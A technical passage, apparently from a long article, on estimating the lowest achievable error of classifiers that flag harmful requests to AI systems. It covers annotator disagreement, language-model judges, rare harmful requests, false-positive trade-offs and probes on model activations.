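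Dawid–Skene, another common method, is unsuitable for estimating the floor because it assumes that every item has one true label. It estimates each annotator's error rates together with the probability that each item is hateful. As annotators are added, these probabilities move towards 0 or 1 even if people remain divided, so a floor calculated from them would eventually be near zero. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses the method to rescore hate-speech classifiers on 1,200 items with three to six annotators each.

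### A floor for offensive language

Keito Inoshita's *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* applies several of these corrections to offensive language as well as emotion. It measures the lowest error a classifier could reach using the text as annotators saw it, when scored against the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

The dataset has 10,753 texts with five labels each. An off-the-shelf classifier was wrong 33.2% of the time. Inoshita's estimates of the floor imply very different answers about how much of that error a better classifier could remove:

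| Estimator | Floor | Irreducible share of the classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the smaller vote share, after removing careless labels | 13.7% | 41% |
| Average of the smaller vote share | 17.3% | 52% |
| NSB, a correction designed for small samples | 20.5% | 62% |
| Mixture model | 21.2% | 64% |

The mixture model uses the whole dataset to estimate how often annotators are nearly unanimous or evenly split, then adjusts the votes on each text accordingly. Inoshita treats the first row as a conservative lower bound because it is biased downward by having only five votes and also excludes labels that look careless. The method assumes that each annotator sometimes ignores the text and answers at random, and it estimates that 15.1% of labels are careless.

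The method probably removes some real disagreement. In a simulation based on the emotion data, which have about three annotators per text, it estimated a careless rate of 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%. The conservative floor can also be far too low in this kind of simulation. In one case it was 21.6% when the true floor was 37.3%.

Another simulation, with seven categories and a true floor of 26.1%, compared the other three estimators. With five annotators, the plain average was 4.4 points too low, NSB was 4.0 points too high and the mixture model was only 0.3 points too high. The mixture model may do worse on real data, because the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumes. The 95% bootstrap interval for the plain average missed the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets, because resampling texts doesn't reveal the bias from having few votes.

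The irreducible share also depends on the classifier, and this one was weak. It had not been trained on these data, and it did about as well as a program that never flags anything would have, since only about 30% of the labels are "offensive". For a better classifier with an error of 25%, the irreducible share would be 55% by the conservative estimate and 85% by the mixture model. The floor itself is more useful than the share, and the evidence suggests it is between 14% and 21%.

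For emotion labels, the estimated share for one classifier ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. Inoshita treats a share above 1 as a warning that the estimated floor is too high or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

### Correcting distorted scores

People and language models can also give a soft label directly, by stating how likely a request is to be harmful. These scores may be distorted. Suppose annotators avoid extreme answers and give groups A, B and C scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.65. Averaging the smaller sides then gives a floor of 33% instead of 7%. Overconfident scores have the opposite effect. Ishida and colleagues found that putting a neural network's own confidence into the formula usually gave too low a floor.

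Calibrating the scores isn't enough on its own to correct the estimate. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, 70% of the requests with a score of 0.7 are harmful. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that don't overlap. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the requests are harmful, but it gives an estimated floor of 50% when the true floor is zero. The estimate from calibrated scores is the floor for a classifier that uses only the score, which can be much higher than the floor for one that uses the request itself.

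Ushio and colleagues show that the true floor can be recovered if the scores at least put the requests in the right order. Their method uses isotonic regression:

1. For each request, collect a score and one ordinary label from the labelling process of interest.
2. Sort the requests by score.
3. Replace the scores with the values that fit the labels best, in squared error, without ever decreasing. This amounts to averaging neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order.
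4. Average the smaller of each new value and 1 minus that value.

If six requests in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, and both are replaced by their average, ½. The new values are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated floor is one sixth. In the three-group example, the distorted scores become 0.022, 0.583 and 0.977, which gives the correct floor of 7%.

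The scores have to order the groups correctly where the order affects the decision. If they placed A above B, the method would merge those groups and return 9%. If they placed B above C, it would merge B and C but still return 7%, because the best rule flags both groups.

If the scores are in the correct order, the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of requests grows. Random noise in the scores adds an error that more requests may not remove. In FeeBee's label-noise tests, isotonic regression was among the most reliable ways to adjust the scores.

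The values from isotonic regression never decrease as the score rises, so they cross one half at a single point. The estimate is the error rate of a classifier that flags every request above that point, and no other cut-off on the score makes fewer errors on the sample. Without the assumption about order, the method gives only an upper bound on the floor, as testing any classifier does. The estimate is also slightly optimistic, because it uses the same labels to choose the cut-off and to measure its error.

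### Language models as annotators

Fifty human votes per request are expensive, so a team might use several language models instead. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared human and model labels on classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. All three researchers and 13 language models labelled every text with the same instructions. In the seven tasks where the human labels were more consistent, two randomly drawn models disagreed 7.5% of the time on texts where the humans were unanimous and 25% on texts where the humans disagreed.

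Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find contested requests, but a less reliable way to measure how contested they are. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models labelling harmful election posts agreed with each other more than human annotators did, so a floor estimated from model disagreement would be too low. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were generally poor at predicting human disagreement.

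Models can also share a bias that adding more votes doesn't remove. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), human annotators marked 46 of 500 Bengali social media posts as hateful, while four language models marked between 9 and 26. A classifier that never flagged anything would be wrong on 9.2% of posts according to the human labels, but on only 1.8% to 5.2% according to the models' labels. The floor can't exceed this classifier's error rate, so it could be much lower when a model provides the labels.

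On safety questions, the choice of model can matter even more. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge 300 queries that sought regulated advice or automated decisions, such as an estimated credit score. The share labelled safe ranged from 13% to 81% across the models. Much of this gap came from one model that labelled most of the queries "dual-use", a middle category. For queries about violence and similar harms, every model labelled fewer than 10% safe.

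The six models also judged whether answers to the queries were safe. For violence and similar harms, they agreed 92% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the advice queries, they agreed 74% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was −0.04. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. This disagreement is about policy, and it would count towards the floor only if the label came from a randomly chosen judge.

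Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve this. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in all six languages that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried. Soft labels from its repeated verdicts would give an estimated floor of zero, even though other models disagreed with it. It is safer to use the models' scores only to rank requests, then apply isotonic regression with human labels. The ranking will contain mistakes, so the result is best treated as an upper bound on the floor.

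### Would a clearer policy remove the disagreement?

Soft-label estimates treat the labelling instructions as fixed, but a team can change them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which surveys what individuals believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks annotators to apply one belief set out in guidelines. Disagreement in a descriptive dataset reflects differences in people's beliefs, whereas in a prescriptive dataset it suggests that the guidelines are unclear or that someone has misapplied them. A classifier built to enforce a company's written policy needs prescriptive labels, so part of its estimated floor may just reflect a poorly drafted policy.

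Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance on mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had originally disagreed on 36% of texts, which implies a floor between 24% and 36% for predicting the label of one random coder. If the balance of labels stayed about the same, they disagreed on about 18% under the new instructions, and the floor was between 10% and 18%. Based on these rough figures from 100 texts, the original instructions seem to have caused around half of the disagreement.

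However, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and they expect much of the disagreement about harassment to persist. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) tested a more targeted approach. It measures whether ambiguity or disagreement is the main problem for each item, then offers annotators either more context or a chance to deliberate. For the most uncertain tenth of online comments in a toxicity task, this reduced ambiguity by 25.7% but disagreement by only 11.2%.

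The remaining disagreement depends on who labels the requests. Suppose annotators fall into two camps that disagree about 40% of requests, and everyone within a camp agrees. If the camps are the same size and a randomly chosen annotator labels each request, the floor is 20%. With the same requests and classifier, the floor drops to 8% if four in five annotators belong to one camp, and to zero if they all do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that annotators' demographics measurably influenced their labels for harmful election posts, so the choice of annotators alone could change the floor of a real dataset.

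A bad policy can therefore have a low floor. If a rule counted every request mentioning a pathogen as harmful, labelers would almost never disagree and the floor would be near zero, but a classifier that followed the rule perfectly would block students and doctors. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that forcing unclear texts into one category can raise agreement while making the labels a worse measure of what the researchers wanted to know.

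## What is the floor when harmful requests are rare?

The 7% floor in the three-group example assumes that half of all requests are harmful. In real traffic, the share can be thousands of times smaller. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages come from people in distress, not people seeking to do harm, but they show that the content a safety classifier is meant to detect can be very rare.

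### Why the rule with the fewest errors can flag nothing

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that each class divides among the three groups in the same proportions as before. A million requests then look like this:

| Group | Benign | Harmful | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 879,120 | 20 | 0.002% |
| B | 99,900 | 140 | 0.14% |
| C | 19,980 | 840 | 4.0% |

No group is more than half harmful, so the rule with the fewest errors flags nothing. Its error rate is 0.1%, but it misses every harmful request. Flagging group C would catch 840 of the 1,000 harmful requests but add 19,980 false alarms and raise the error rate to 2.0%.

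The floor is 0.1%, but a representation with no information would have the same floor. In this example, the floor equals the share of requests that are harmful until that share reaches about 2.3%, the point at which half of group C is harmful.

People often overlook how much the share of flags that are correct falls when harmful requests are rare, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, therefore reports this share for a population in which 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, 79% of the flags on group C would be correct, but only 4% would be if one case in 1,000 were malicious. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

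Balanced error avoids the first problem by averaging the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Flagging nothing gives a balanced error of 50%. The best rule flags groups B and C, which gives a balanced error of (12% + 2%)/2 = 7%, however rare harmful requests are. This rule flags every group whose η exceeds the overall harmful share, and it includes B because B's η of 0.14% is just above the overall share of 0.1%.

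Few companies would want to use the rule that minimises balanced error. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, that rule treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Per million requests, it catches 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raises 119,880 false alarms, or about 122 for each harmful request caught.

### The best possible trade-off

The floor can be described by a frontier, which gives the lowest false negative rate that any classifier could achieve with the same representation at each false positive rate. A single number can't describe the floor for every developer, because some can accept more false alarms than others.

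In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that a rule based on the likelihood ratio reaches this frontier. The ratio, P₁(x)/P₀(x), is how many times more common a representation is among harmful requests than among benign ones. It is 42 in group C, 1.4 in B and 0.023 in A. The rule flags the groups in that order until it reaches the limit on false positives. If flagging all of the next group would exceed the limit, the rule flags a random fraction of that group.

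For each percentage point of false positives, flagging requests in group C catches 42% of all harmful requests, while flagging requests in B catches only 1.4%. A rule that flags some of B while leaving part of C unflagged could therefore catch more harmful requests under the same false-positive limit by flagging less of B and more of C.

| Limit on false positive rate | What the best rule flags | Harmful requests caught | False alarms per harmful request caught |
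|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% of C | 4.2% | 24 |
| 1% | half of C | 42% | 24 |
| 2% | C | 84% | 24 |
| 5% | C and 30% of B | 88% | 57 |
| 12% | B and C | 98% | 122 |

Only the last column depends on how rare harmful requests are. The frontier stays the same as long as the mix of requests within each class doesn't change.

A developer can also fix the false negative rate and minimise false positives. In the example, missing at most 5% of harmful requests requires a false positive rate of at least 9.9%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds this way for a monitor that checks whether models' answers are factual, and reports many false alarms when the permitted miss rate is low.

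### Choosing a point by cost

If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm and a share θ of requests is harmful, a request is worth flagging when its likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − θ)/(cθ). With one harmful request in 1,000, this threshold is 999/c. Group C is worth flagging if c is above about 24, B if c is above about 714, and A only if c is above about 44,000. With equal classes, A was worth flagging if c was above 44.

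A rough idea of the costs may be enough, since the best rule flags all of C and nothing else for any c between 24 and 714. That rule has a false positive rate of 2%, and below about 24 the best rule flags nothing, so weighing costs would not lead a team to the 1% point on the frontier. A team that can't exceed a 1% false positive rate has to impose that limit directly. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend limiting one error rate when people can't agree on the costs, or when weighing them would be morally unacceptable, as in some medical diagnoses.

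### Why a high AUC can mislead

The best possible AUC in the example is 0.97, but no classifier can catch more than 42% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. AUC is the average share of harmful requests caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight.

Another representation could have the same AUC and be far more useful. Suppose 94% of harmful requests are unmistakable and the other 6% look exactly like benign ones. The best AUC is again 0.97, but a classifier can catch all of the first group with no false positives.

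Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that average performance also misleads in practice. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B to judge the safety of prompts and responses, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it cut the share of unsafe texts caught from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so many mistakes had scores as extreme as the correct answers and no cut-off could separate them. In one case, the score for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% unsafe as the model reasoned.

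This drop is excess error, because the model wrote its reasoning from the same text. Averaging the two versions' scores recovered most of what each did well.

### Estimating the best balanced error and AUC

In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio and colleagues show how to estimate both quantities from soft labels. For balanced error, the formula is

**Best balanced error = average of ½ × min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))**

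Dividing by θ and 1 − θ gives the two classes equal weight, no matter how rare one is. With the figures for one harmful request in 1,000, groups A, B and C contribute 1, 5 and 1 percentage points, a total of 7%.

The AUC formula compares pairs of requests with posteriors η and η′:

**Best AUC = 1 − average of min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)) / (2θ(1 − θ))**

The best score ranks the request with the higher posterior first. This ranking is wrong if that request is benign and the other is harmful, which has a probability equal to the smaller product. The denominator is the probability that a random pair contains one request of each class, so the fraction is the share of such pairs that even the best score ranks incorrectly. In the example, this is about 2.9%.

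Each formula has an alternative that uses the larger of the two terms. Both versions are right on average, but one may vary less between samples. Ushio and colleagues give a test for choosing between them and prove that the version with the smaller term is better when the classes are equally common or the Bayes error is low enough.

They also prove limits on the estimation error. Assuming exact soft labels, their formulas give the following numbers of requests for an estimate within 0.01 of the truth at 95% confidence:

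| Quantity | Equal classes | One harmful request in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced error, θ known | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| AUC, θ known | 150,000 | 37 million |
| Balanced error, θ estimated from the sample | 1.6 million | 400 million |
| AUC, θ estimated from the sample | 18 million | 4.4 billion |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual errors are usually much smaller. But even the 4,600 in the first row assumes exact soft labels, which are unrealistic when harm is rare. In group A, one request in 44,000 is harmful. If the soft labels were one in 2,000 instead, the estimated best balanced error would be 28% rather than 7%. No realistic panel of annotators could detect the difference. Fifty annotators would probably all call such a request benign, giving a soft label of zero and making the estimate too low.

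Isotonic regression can still correct distorted soft labels, but the guarantee for balanced error is 500 times weaker when one request in 1,000 is harmful than when the classes are equal in size. The error that random noise in the soft labels can add is also divided by θ.

Ushio and colleagues tested the estimators on 10,000 simulated points from two bell-shaped classes, with 20% in the rarer class. The best possible balanced error was 7.9% and the best possible AUC was 0.977. The estimates were close to both values, even when the soft labels were distorted, as long as isotonic regression was used to correct the labels. Without the correction, the estimates were off by about ten times the width of the confidence intervals.

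In a further test, added noise put some pairs of soft labels in the wrong order. The estimates stayed accurate with 2.4% of pairs reversed, but the confidence intervals missed the true value at 4.9% and above. These results are encouraging for moderately unbalanced data, but a 20% share is still 200 times one in 1,000.

Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, use soft labels to estimate the false positive and false negative rates of the rule that makes the fewest errors. With one harmful request in 1,000, this rule flags nothing, so the estimates would be 0% and 100%. They also estimate the share of one class as the fraction of soft labels that fall on its side of one half, which here would give a harmful share of zero. Ushio and colleagues point out that this method can remain wrong however large the sample is.

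The approach becomes more useful with a cut-off t below one half:

- **False positive rate** = average of (1 − η) over all requests, counting only those with η ≥ t, divided by 1 − θ.
- **False negative rate** = average of η over all requests, counting only those with η < t, divided by θ.

Repeating this for many values of t traces out the frontier. Small errors in η still matter, because the second formula divides by θ.

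### How many benign examples are enough?

Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no false positives among n benign requests would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is 2,995, so the team needs at least that many benign requests, even if the classifier flags none of them. Tong and colleagues give the general formula for the minimum sample size, log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit on the rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a limit of 5% at the same confidence level, the minimum is 59.

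A sample of 2,995 benign requests is rarely enough in practice. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, would have a 45% chance of flagging at least one request and failing the test. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 benign requests, and measuring it to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000.

Setting the threshold on the same sample requires extra caution. With 10,000 benign requests, a team might choose the threshold that flags exactly ten of them. The true false positive rate would then exceed 0.1% about 58% of the time, according to the formula Tong and colleagues use. To keep that risk below 5%, the team would have to choose a threshold that flags at most four.

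Many benchmarks are much too small to measure the low false positive rates that matter when harmful requests are rare. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, reports an AUC of 0.966 on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests. A single false positive among those 210 is a rate of 0.48%, and even with none, a true rate of up to 1.4% would be plausible.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when harmful requests are rare. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false positive rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for a guardrail that checks models' responses, but warns that its benign datasets may contain a few unsafe examples. If one in 1,000 examples labelled benign is actually harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

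Harmful examples are also hard to collect. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 1,000 harmful examples in a random sample means labelling about a million requests. If the labellers wrongly mark one benign request in 1,000 as harmful, about half of the examples labelled harmful will be benign. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a method that controls both error rates by leaving difficult cases undecided. If either class has too few examples, the method leaves every case undecided.

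### Why the floor at 0.1% is harder to estimate

Measuring a classifier's false positive rate requires only enough correctly labelled benign requests. Estimating the error floor at that rate also requires knowing how well the best possible classifier would perform, and that performance can depend on a handful of unusual benign requests.

In the original sample of 1,000, group C contains 10 benign and 420 harmful requests. Suppose a richer representation splits C into one subgroup with all 10 benign requests and 20 harmful ones, and another with only the other 400 harmful requests. The best balanced error is still 7%, because the best rule flags both subgroups, and the best AUC rises only from 0.97 to 0.98. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmful requests that a classifier can catch rises from 4% to 80%.

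Neighbour-based estimators would struggle to find such a subgroup. In a sample with equal classes, 97.7% of group C is harmful. Even if the 10 benign requests were spread evenly through it, 79% of neighbourhoods of ten requests would contain only harmful ones. Those neighbourhoods would look the same as ones from a region with no benign requests.

The best balanced error puts only a loose limit on the frontier. Any classifier's two error rates must add up to at least 14%, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it must miss at least 13.9% of harmful requests. The true minimum in the original example is 95.8%.

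Estimators of the whole frontier exist in differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. In that field, the same curve shows how well an observer could tell whether a dataset included that person. Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, use kernel density estimates of both distributions and calculate the curve from the ratio of the two estimates. They prove that the entire estimated curve approaches the true one as the sample grows.

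Askin and colleagues also estimate single points by turning each one into a Bayes error problem. For example, a rule that flags likelihood ratios above 42 makes the fewest errors in a population with 42 benign requests for every harmful one. Changing the class balance therefore lets the nearest-neighbour methods described earlier estimate any point. But even with 100 million one-dimensional samples, the margin of error they guarantee is about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the false positive rate of interest.

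*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, no method of checking a claimed privacy guarantee can keep both false alarms and missed violations unlikely. A method can do both if the likelihood ratio either always rises or always falls as the measured value increases. For a harm classifier, the equivalent assumption is that a request with a higher score is always at least as likely to be harmful as one with a lower score.

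Stronger assumptions reduce the data needed but can give very wrong answers. Tong and colleagues avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Under that assumption, a best balanced error of 7% means a classifier can catch 73% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%, and 44% at 0.1%. For the three groups, which have the same best balanced error, the correct figures are 42% and 4%.

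## Is the representation at fault, or the classifier?

A team can't tell from a classifier's error rate whether to replace the representation or the classifier. Suppose a classifier in the three-group example flags only group C, so it is wrong 9% of the time. Its input might be the embedding that merges groups A and B, which has a 9% floor. Or its input might be a single activation that is 1 for group B, 2 for A and 3 for C, and the classifier might have only one cut-off. One cut-off can't flag both B and C without also flagging A, so the best option is to flag C alone. But the activation still separates all three groups, so a classifier with two cut-offs would reach the 7% floor. The one-cut-off classifier makes the same 90 mistakes as the one that uses the merged embedding.

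### Five parts of an error rate

The error on real traffic is the sum of five parts:

**observed error = floor of the text + representation + classifier family + finite data + change of population**

| Part | Definition | Size in the three-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of the text | Lowest error of any classifier that reads the text | 7% |
| Representation | Floor of the representation minus floor of the text | 2 points if an embedding merges A and B |
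| Classifier family | Lowest error within the permitted family minus floor of the representation | 2 points with one cut-off and the order B, A, C |
| Finite data | Error of the trained classifier on the training population minus lowest error within the family | 0.7 points on average with 5 training examples from B |
| Change of population | Error on real traffic minus error on the training population | 17.5 points if harmful requests move from C to B |

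The finite-data figure is for a classifier that flags a group when most of that group's training examples are harmful. With about 42 training examples in all, five of them from group B, the classifier mislabels B 35% of the time and loses 2 points each time it does.

For the last row, suppose the 490 harmful requests in B and C become evenly split between the two groups. A classifier that flags only C now makes 265 errors instead of 90. The best rule still flags both B and C and makes 70 errors, so the classifier's error rate nearly triples while the floor stays the same. This last part of the error can also be negative, because real traffic may be easier to classify than the training data.

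The split depends on the order of the comparisons. If the classifier in the last row has one cut-off and the order B, A, C, retraining it on the new traffic wouldn't help, so one could equally blame the classifier family for the 17.5 points. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, make the same point about their own four-part split of the error in 169 image encoders. They assumed a floor of zero and measured how much error came from the encoder's design, from linear probes failing to extract what the encoder had learned, and from limited data for the probe and for the encoder. The failure of linear probes was once the largest part, but limited data for the probe has since overtaken it.

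Dubois and colleagues estimated how well a probe would do with unlimited data by using its error on its own training images. That is reasonable with their million or so images, but it would fail for a typical harm probe, which can fit a few thousand labels perfectly.

### Information that is present but unusable

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a classifier that can't decrypt it will do no better than guessing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce V-information, which measures how much information a particular family of classifiers, V, can extract.

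Each classifier in V gives a probability for each label. Its loss on a request is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any classifier in V can reach when it sees the representation X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing anything. The V-information is the improvement:

**I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)**

If V contains every possible classifier, this quantity is the ordinary mutual information between the representation and the label. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include classifiers that ignore the input.

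In the three-group example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before the classifier sees anything and 0.255 bits after it learns the group, so the representation contains 0.745 bits about the label. A classifier with one cut-off can't use all of this:

| Order of the groups | Information present | Usable with one cut-off | Lowest error with one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.745 bits | 0.598 bits | 9% |
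| A, B, C | 0.745 bits | 0.657 bits | 7% |

Renumbering the groups adds no information, but it makes more of the information usable. This is consistent with the proof that processing can't lower the floor, because the floor is the lowest error over all classifiers and V-information concerns only some of them. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares the effect to the way models learn more easily from embeddings than from counts of word sequences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a label but little that is usable, if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way. The concentric circles described earlier are an extreme case, because their floor is zero but so is the V-information for logistic regression.

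V-information is much easier to estimate than the floor. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, typically with an error proportional to 1/√n, provided that V isn't too complex. A team could therefore measure what linear probes can extract from 4,096 activations, even though it can't reliably measure their floor. A low result would be a reason to try another family of classifiers, but it wouldn't be evidence of a high floor.

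### Six tests

No single probe's error, however high, proves that the floor is high, but several tests together can narrow down the cause:

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a stronger classifier on the same representation | Error falls | The first classifier was too weak |
| Use other layers or fine-tune the encoder | Error falls | The first representation had lost information or made it hard to use |
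| Add training data | Error keeps falling | Some of the error came from limited data |
| Train a classifier that sees only words | It matches the probe | The test set can't show whether the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary |
| Test on matched pairs that share alarming words | The probe separates them | The representation contains more than the alarming words |
| Read near-identical inputs with opposite labels | People can't separate them either | The text lacks context, or the labels are in dispute |

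A lack of improvement is usually less informative than an improvement. If a stronger classifier doesn't reduce the error, the error may already be at the floor, but there may also be too little data, or the classifier may still be too weak. A high floor becomes plausible when several kinds of classifier level off at about the same error as training data is added, and people who read the remaining mistakes can't tell the two classes apart.

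### Stronger classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared low-compute and high-compute ways to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and measured how many harmful prompts each one caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate language model 2% of the size of the one being protected. Retraining only the protected model's final layer did slightly better than a separate model 25% of its size.

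The final layer computes its output from the activations of the layer below, so those activations must have contained whatever information it used. The comparison with most of the probes is not quite equal, because the retrained layer's prompt ended with an added question asking whether the text was harmful and theirs didn't. The fairest comparison is with the "suffix probe", which used a single vector taken after the same question and still did worse than the retrained layer. The retrained layer could use the activations of every token and wasn't limited to a linear rule, so the suffix probe's extra errors came from its single vector, its linear rule or both.

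Another pair of probes isolates the effect of summarising a prompt. The first averaged the activations over all tokens. The second was trained in the same way, but when tested it scored each token separately, smoothed the scores and took the highest. The first did worse than even the smallest language model, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect on the average. The summary was at fault here, since the full activations contained enough information to do better.

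Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. One would expect this if the remaining errors came from the training data or were irreducible, but it doesn't show which.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, a six-layer network using a single vector scored an F1 of 84% on the prompts in the AEGIS 2.0 dataset. WildGuard, a text-reading model more than 500 times larger, scored 82%. The vector therefore contained enough information to match a good text classifier. The study does not compare the network with a linear probe on the same vectors, so it is unclear how much the extra layers contributed.

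### Training a classifier to identify intent

A text classifier can also improve without any new input. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read 1,275 difficult prompts, describe in a sentence what the user wanted and label the prompt as safe or harmful. They then used these annotations to train Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it on five other datasets:

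| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuned on the intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for correct labels | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for correct labels and accurate intents | 0.836 |

All four versions were tested on the same prompts, so the error floor set by the text was the same for each, and the improvement must have come from removing excess error. Only part of the improvement is due to the intents, since ordinary training on the labels would probably have helped too. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, but even there both versions had to generate an intent before a label.

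Missing information plainly did not cause some of the corrected mistakes. In several cases, the fine-tuned model correctly described a prompt's harmless purpose but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because it contained alarming words. The version trained with both rewards gave nearly the same descriptions and the right labels.

Ferrao and colleagues also found that three other trained versions corrected 66% to 73% of the fine-tuned model's errors on three datasets, counting an error as corrected if at least one version got it right. The remaining 30% or so included dual-use requests and harmless prompts with alarming wording. The floor could be lower than 30% of the error, because a fourth method might correct more, or higher, because with three attempts some of the corrections will have been lucky. The annotators also inferred each intent from the prompt alone, so this training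 can't supply a purpose that the text doesn't reveal.

### Other layers

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared probes on one layer with probes that combine scores from every layer, using nine language models and seven safety datasets. Combining layers raised the average AUC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 5% false positive rate rose from 69% to 75%. On a dataset left out of training, combining layers raised the average AUC from 0.842 to 0.898.

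Sim and Park's probes read only the final token's vector, which takes in information from earlier tokens at each layer. A later vector can therefore contain information that an earlier one lacks, and a combination of layers can have a lower floor than any one of them. If the probes read the activations for all tokens, a later layer could not have a lower floor than an earlier one, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. The gain could also mean that combining layers made the same information easier to use. Comparing a strong nonlinear classifier on one layer with the same classifier on all layers would help to separate the two explanations.

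Fine-tuning the encoder is a more drastic version of this test. If a probe fails but fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels succeeds, the text contains the information needed to predict the labels. The original activations may have lost that information or contained it in a form the probe couldn't use.

### When a higher floor gives a lower error

Compression can reduce error when training data are limited, as described earlier, even if it raises the floor. A formula in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* shows how large the effect can be. It covers two equally common Gaussian classes whose activations all vary independently by the same amount. The classifier estimates the mean of each class from N examples and assigns each new request to the nearer mean. With d activations and a distance of Δ standard deviations between the true means, its error is approximately

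**Φ(−√S / √(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4SN²))), where S = Δ²/4**

As N grows, the terms that contain it vanish and the error approaches the floor, Φ(−Δ/2). When N is small, the error depends heavily on d, because the classifier has to estimate d numbers for each class and every estimate is slightly wrong.

Suppose the full representation has 1,000 activations and a Δ of 2. Compressing it to 100 activations loses some of the separation and reduces S from 1 to 0.8.

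| Training examples per class | Error with 1,000 activations | Error with 100 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 15.9% | 18.6% |

The compressed version is better until there are about 1,700 examples per class, which can be hard to collect when harmful requests are rare.

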